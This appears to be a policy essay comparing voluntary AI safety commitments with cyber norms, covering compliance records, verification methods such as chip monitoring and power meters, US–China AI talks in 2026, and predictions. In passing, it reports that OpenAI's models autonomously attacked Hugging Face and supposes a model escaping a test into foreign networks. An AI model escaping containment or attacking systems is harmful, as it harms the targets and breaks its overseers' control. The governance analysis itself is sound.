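| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | One company | Both | High for early safeguards, low for later ones | Staff and invited evaluators | Loss of trust | Some safeguards came sooner, but Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before anything tested it |
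| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies | Action | Mixed | Anyone, for published documents; otherwise staff | Bad publicity | Two companies let a government institute test their models |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | Both | High for publishing a framework, low for the rest | Anyone, for published documents; otherwise staff | Bad publicity | 12 companies had published frameworks by December 2025, several just before the deadline |
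| Pall Mall code, 2025 | 27 states | Both | Fairly high in parts | Parliaments, courts and researchers who examine phones | None | Debate inside governments, but no known cancelled purchase |

Conduct changed most clearly after two promises, the US–China agreement and the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework. Both were fairly precise, and outsiders could see much of what the parties did. But China had to give up far more to comply than the AI companies did. It had to forgo valuable thefts, and it held back mainly while the United States was threatening sanctions. The companies only had to publish a document, and the prospect of embarrassment seems to have been enough for most of them. NATO's target of spending 2 per cent of GDP on defence was just as precise and visible, but meeting it was expensive, and many allies missed it for years.

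Eight cases can't establish which features matter. Even if only three did (precision, visibility and a penalty), and each was either present or absent, they could combine in eight ways. Eight cases would then provide an average of one example of each combination, with no second case of the same kind to compare it with. The features also tend to occur together. Promises that outsiders can easily check are often easy to keep, so it is hard to say whether the parties complied because outsiders could check or because complying was easy. The cases aren't independent either, since the Seoul text repeated most of the White House promises. The pattern is good enough to suggest predictions about AI, but the differences between states and companies affect how much to trust those predictions.

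### Few companies and many states

The UN norms apply to 193 states. Only 20 companies signed the Seoul commitments, and the Future of Life Institute could cover the leading AI developers in 2026 by grading nine companies. A small group can agree on more precise wording, and critics can follow what each member does. Among the cyber promises, the US–China agreement and the Pall Mall code had fewer parties than the UN norms or the Paris Call and were more precise.

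Having few developers helps less if an important one stays out. A state that refrains from hacking hospitals spares them its own attacks even if another state carries on, but a developer that withholds a dangerous model may protect nobody if a rival sells a similar one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), makes the same point about governments, arguing that with some AI risks, one-sided restraint puts the careful party at a disadvantage and does little to reduce the danger. The absence of Alibaba and DeepSeek from the Seoul commitments therefore matters more than the absence of two average-sized countries from the Paris Call.

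In both fields, whoever makes a voluntary promise decides whether to keep it, but a company must also obey the laws of the countries where it operates. California turned the promise to follow a safety framework into a legal duty less than two years after the Seoul summit, whereas the UN norms are still voluntary after eleven years. This is probably the most important difference in AI's favour, although no regulator is publicly known to have penalised a developer under the new laws.

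Companies also find it harder than intelligence agencies do to keep secrets when their own staff object. An engineer who thinks a release is reckless can resign, talk to a journalist or, in California, report a catastrophic risk with legal protection against retaliation. An intelligence officer who reveals a secret operation risks prison. The legal protection may not always work, since Baker and colleagues cite reports that leading AI companies had suppressed whistleblowers. They also cite cases of companies rushing products to market and spending less on safety than they had promised.

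Customers are a weaker check. A bank or hospital can refuse to buy from a developer that skips its safety tests, a kind of influence that nobody has over a foreign spy agency. But buyers also want the most capable model at a good price, and they have little reason to pay more to reduce a risk that falls mainly on other people. Neither xAI's missed deadline nor Google's late safety report is known to have cost the company much business.

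### What outsiders can see

A model's release is public, so anyone can check whether a safety report came with it, but training and internal use are mostly hidden. Many AI safety promises apply most clearly at release, which leaves a gap for that hidden work, much like the one the UN infrastructure norm leaves for hidden access.

Breaking a safety promise usually leaves no attack to trace. When Russian hackers cut off Ukraine's electricity, the victims knew something had happened and had damaged equipment to examine. If a company skips a test or raises a threshold without telling anyone, no victim has a reason to investigate, and nearly all the evidence is in the company's own files. Any harm may come months later and look like an ordinary accident. In the deterrence condition, the chance of discovery is therefore lower than for a destructive cyberattack, but the chance of correctly attributing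 a breach once it is discovered is close to 100 per cent.

Training a leading AI model is easier to inspect than a cyber operation. A few skilled people can carry out a serious cyber operation with ordinary computers, while training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, often for months, in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Inspectors might therefore be able to check a promise to limit the largest training runs, if the developer or its government let them in.

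### Stronger rivalry

A government that keeps a cyber promise often gives up little in peacetime. It can leave a rival's power grid alone and still spy on the rival, as most states prefer to do anyway. An AI developer that delays a model to keep a safety commitment may lose customers, investors and researchers within weeks. NATO allies also benefit when other members keep the alliance's cyber pledge, whereas an AI company that keeps its promise to pause helps its competitors.

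Governments can have the same problem. Baker and colleagues observed in 2025 that both American and Chinese lawmakers seemed to be backing away from stricter rules because neither country wanted to fall behind. This competition makes it harder to sustain restraint that means giving up an advantage than it was in most of the cyber cases. The closest parallel is commercial spying, which gave China's companies an immediate advantage, and restraint there did not last.

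Rivalry can also make breaches easier to discover. A competitor has the expertise to notice a missing test and a commercial reason to complain. But it may stay silent if it has skipped the same test, and Anthropic and OpenAI both made some of their restrictions depend on what competitors did.

### Cyber policy as a blueprint

*Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025) is one of the fullest comparisons of the two fields. Rice and Lindsey Curtet wrote it for the Paris Peace Forum, which runs the Paris Call, shortly before the Paris AI summit. Their evidence came from five expert workshops and a survey of 50 people in 20 countries, mostly in Europe and North America. They chose cyber policy as a model over aviation or nuclear power because it also deals with a technology that changes quickly.

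They credit cyber policy with four achievements:

- forums that work by consensus and build trust
- agreement that international law applies in cyberspace
- a larger role for companies, researchers and civil society
- practical cooperation in groups with a specific task

All four achievements concern how people negotiate and work together, and none shows that a government called off an attack. Rice and Lindsey Curtet describe the record more accurately when they list problems, including slow negotiations, overlapping rules, weak enforcement and the difficulty of attribution. A blueprint based only on the achievements would produce useful meetings but would not make an AI developer keep an expensive promise.

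Practical cooperation offers the most useful lesson for AI. Examples include the International Counter Ransomware Initiative, which has 68 members, and an INTERPOL centre that has sent more than 800 reports to police in over 150 countries since 2017. The number of reports does not show how many crimes the police stopped. Still, these groups have a clear job, and all their members want to catch the same criminals. AI companies and governments could cooperate in much the same way against people who misuse models, because their interests in stopping misuse are mostly the same.

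Rice and Lindsey Curtet also point out that attribution may be easier when hackers use somebody else's AI model. Google and OpenAI had traced some misuse of their models to particular groups, in some cases before any harm occurred. The developer can see what its users ask for, which gives it evidence that a hacked power company would not have. This advantage largely disappears when users download a model and run it on their own computers. It also does not help outsiders check the developer, because a company like OpenAI controls the records of its own conduct. Rice and Lindsey Curtet deliberately limited their study to harmful use by outsiders, so their comparison does not cover a company that breaks its own safety promises.

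In their survey of past diplomacy, they found that countries discuss the use and security of a technology more easily than limits on innovation. The Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks are too high is a limit on innovation, so cyber diplomacy about use and security is a poor guide to it.

One of their judgements already looks dated. In early 2025 their experts expected AI to make attacks faster, more frequent and available to more people, without changing the basic nature of cyber risk in the short term. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face seventeen months later, they used familiar methods, but no person had chosen the victim. Rice and Lindsey Curtet had warned that autonomous systems could make it unclear who is responsible. A rule for AI accidents cannot assume, as cyber norms do, that some government or group intended the attack.

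### Military AI at the UN

Military AI is a closer match for the UN norms, because the parties would again be states making promises about their own armed forces. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a study published by UNIDIR in September, examines what cyber diplomacy can offer future talks on military AI in four areas: convergence, cooperation, accountability and confidence building. In cyber diplomacy, states built confidence by setting up a directory of contact points, but they never agreed on how to hold a government accountable for breaking a norm.

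Talks on military AI are at an early stage. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes the first informal UN exchanges on the subject, held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. These exchanges could lead to a single permanent forum, but GCSP expects difficulty because several separate initiatives already exist and the great powers are reluctant to make norms together. Sweijs and Romansky (2024) had already called the field crowded in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*.

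The cyber precedent suggests that even a successful forum would be slow, since 17 years passed between Russia's treaty proposal and the eleven norms. Armed forces are adopting AI much faster, so a forum that slow would write rules for systems they had already bought and used.

### Small steps and binding rules

In Stanford FSI's *Big Frameworks Won't Fix AI's Global Governance Gaps*, a former South Korean delegate to the UN cyber talks instead recommends updating existing rules one industry at a time, which the article calls "minimum viable progress". The delegate took part in the talks in 2021 and 2022 and found many countries more interested in opposing their rivals' proposals than in reaching agreement. By contrast, a technical UN body that sets vehicle standards began discussing car cyber security in 2018 and approved Regulation 155 in 2020. Japan and South Korea soon adopted it, and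 the body later extended it to scooters and motorcycles.

Regulation 155 and the UN norms differed in more than size. The regulation is a binding technical rule with a common standard for auditing vehicles. Manufacturers need to satisfy such rules to sell their cars, and they benefit from having one standard for many countries. Under the UN norms, rival states are supposed to restrain their own spies and armed forces without gaining market access in return. The regulation may have succeeded because it was narrow, because it was binding or because the industry wanted it.

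The Pall Mall code helps separate these explanations because it is narrow but voluntary, and nobody has shown that it stopped a purchase of spyware. The US–China agreement was also narrow, and China complied only briefly. Narrow scope therefore seems to make agreement easier, but compliance with a burdensome promise seems to depend on something else, such as an audit or the loss of a market.

Regulating one industry at a time would also leave a gap. Rules for cars can require a safe driving system and rules for hospitals can require a reliable diagnostic tool, but neither would cover a developer that trains a general-purpose model and uses it internally before anyone puts it in a car or hospital. The Stanford article recommends focusing more on the industries AI affects than on AI itself. This approach suits ordinary product safety better than the risks the Seoul commitments were meant to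 address.

### What inspectors could check

Researchers have recently studied how two governments could check each other's AI development without stealing each other's secrets. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors would have to confirm two things: that the work a country declares follows the rules, and that the country is not doing other work in secret. They propose six largely independent methods for doing so.

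| Method | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Current chips may be insecure, and one side may not trust the supplier |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
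| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare physical measurements with the declared work and rerun samples of it | Both sides need a computing centre they trust for the reruns |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
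| National intelligence | Each government spies on the other's AI projects | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The last three methods rely on people and could start soonest. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple enough to set up now, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. The first three could eventually give more exact results, but a violator could probably get round them until engineers solve a long list of problems. Having several methods helps because a colleague may still report someone who fools the power meters.

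*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how inspectors could check for a forbidden training run. They would first find the chips, which they could start doing immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure nobody removed them. Later, servers around the world might send messages to each chip and use the delay in its reply to estimate how far away it was. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

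The next step is to compare the chip-hours a data centre could have provided with the chip-hours inspectors can account for. In a hypothetical example, a data centre has 10,000 chips, which can provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Inspectors confirm that permitted work used 6.9 million of them, which leaves 300,000 unexplained. If the smallest forbidden training run needs 2 million chip-hours, the centre cannot have carried one out that month. But ten such centres would have 3 million unexplained chip-hours between them, which is enough. Developers are getting better at spreading training over several sites, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small centres as well.

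One way to limit this is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a model's written answers to users, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could set up these links with small changes to existing technology, provided inspectors had physical access.

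Governments might also want to verify the results of a safety test. A protected area inside a chip could run a test that both sides had approved, while hiding the model from the inspectors and the test from the developer. The inspectors would need proof that the developer was deploying the same model they had tested. The result would still be only as reliable as the test, and Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of such tests is immature. Anthropic's biological tests had this problem.

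Most of these methods need years of development. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one type of secure processor, which could be added to existing chips, might take less than two years to design and test. They think physical inspections can often make up for missing technology if governments have enough political will. Their whole analysis assumes this political will, but rival powers have shown few signs of it in the cyber talks.

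Verification would also leave open the hardest question, whether a model is safe. Baker and colleagues stress that inspectors might establish that a model's training stayed under a computing limit without knowing whether that made the model safe. Better training methods can let a small training run produce a model as powerful as one from an earlier large run, so a limit that worked when governments agreed on it could soon become too loose.

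Many of the same methods would work inside one country. A government could require developers to keep records of their chip use and let inspectors examine them, without waiting for an agreement with a rival country. A legal right of access would also remove the main weakness of METR's work at Anthropic, which was that the company could choose what to show.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

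The presidents of the United States and China met three times in 2026, and their governments' accounts did not quite match. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared the two official summaries of the Beijing summit in May. Both governments claimed to have achieved stability, but Washington emphasised practical deals, while Beijing emphasised a doctrine. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' comments, describes the promise of the newly announced channels for dialogue as uncertain.

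The clearest results on AI came from Xi's visit to Washington in September. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence and said the next round would be in November. Both governments also announced a channel for reporting incidents, and they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

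The difference in names is probably harmless for now. President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government's English text did not use it. Most researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people, so a later American official could argue that the incident channel covers only such systems, while China expects it to cover any AI.

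The results of the Shenzhen summit on 19 November were vaguer. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China emphasised keeping AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it. Trump had resisted new curbs when Xi called for safeguards in September, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that the two still disagreed in Shenzhen, where Trump rejected global regulation of AI.

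A day later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific promise, telling CNBC that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no mention of this in the written statements released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

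The two governments disagreed about what their 2015 agreement on commercial spying covered, even though it was written down and backed by a threat of sanctions. The promise on military AI is much less firm and leaves far more room for disagreement. A commander who spends an hour checking each target is involved in the decision, but perhaps so is one who approves a hundred targets in a minute. Another country would see only the strike and could not tell how carefully the commander had checked the target.

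There is no comparable penalty either. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened export limits on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting. Chip controls could put pressure on China, but neither government is publicly known to have linked them to a promise on AI safety. If China expects the controls to stay whatever it does, they give it no reason to keep such a promise, much like the tariffs that followed the renewed theft of trade secrets.

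The incident channel has better prospects because it requires neither side to give anything up. Suppose an American company's model escaped from a test and entered Chinese networks, as OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face. A quick call could help persuade Beijing that the intrusion was an accident and give its engineers useful technical details. Both governments would want that call to work. Like the UN's contact directory, the channel would help much less if the government being called had ordered an attack.

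Its value will depend on practical details, such as who answers the phone and what counts as an incident. California's legal definition of an incident did not cover the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders could judge its value partly by whether the two governments publish a definition, name the responsible offices and hold test calls.

### Five predictions

Developers will probably keep publishing safety documents longer than they keep promises of restraint. Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause but added regular Risk Reports, and three other leading developers weakened their pledges to pause while continuing to publish frameworks. The main counterexample is OpenAI, which says it paused some work on its Astra model under its framework. xAI also counts against the prediction because it missed a publication date. The prediction would be wrong if, by the end of 2028, more leading developers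 had stopped publishing safety documents than had weakened their conditions for a pause. Documents required by law should not count, since companies would have to publish them anyway.

If a future summit asks companies to publish a specific document by a set date, many will publish in the last few weeks, and most of those that miss the date will still have nothing a year later. Roughly this happened after the Seoul summit, where Mistral and Z.ai were among the companies that missed the date. NATO allies that had missed their spending target for years did eventually increase their budgets, but they did so after Russia invaded Ukraine and under heavy American pressure. It would count against the prediction if companies published steadily, with no rush before the deadline, or if most latecomers caught up within a year without a new law or a major accident.

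When a promise leaves an important term undefined, the first serious accusation will lead to an argument about what the term means. China and the United States disagreed about national security, Google pointed out that its model was experimental, and OpenAI said its own framework was ambiguous. Russia and Iran are exceptions, because they denied their attacks. An AI company usually cannot deny that it released a model, so it has more reason to dispute the wording. Anthropic admitted to late testing in 2024, but that promise included a deadline. This prediction would be wrong if accused developers, or the governments that made the Shenzhen promise, regularly accepted their critics' reading of a vague term and admitted a breach.

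When a breach has no victim, outsiders will usually learn of it from staff, evaluators with inside access or compulsory disclosure. METR needed access to Anthropic to establish how close the company was to its research threshold, whereas Hugging Face noticed an attack on its own systems. The best counterexample is the Midas Project, which compared public documents and accused OpenAI of breaking its framework. That method works when a company publishes enough to contradict itself, but it cannot reveal a test that those documents don't mention. Court cases and regulators' files may eventually show how many breaches there were and who found them. If outsiders discovered most of them from public information alone, inside access is less important than these examples suggest.

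A promise to give up something valuable will not last if nobody can verify it, breaking it carries no penalty, and a competitor gains when it is kept. China went back to stealing trade secrets as the threat of sanctions faded, and Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because rivals might not stop. The strongest evidence against this is Lewis's example of the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose members mostly keep to its limits because they agree about the danger. AI developers might do the same if they became equally worried. The clearest refutation would be a company that kept a promise to withhold a profitable model for a year while a rival sold a similar one, if no law required it to wait and internal records showed that it waited because of the promise.
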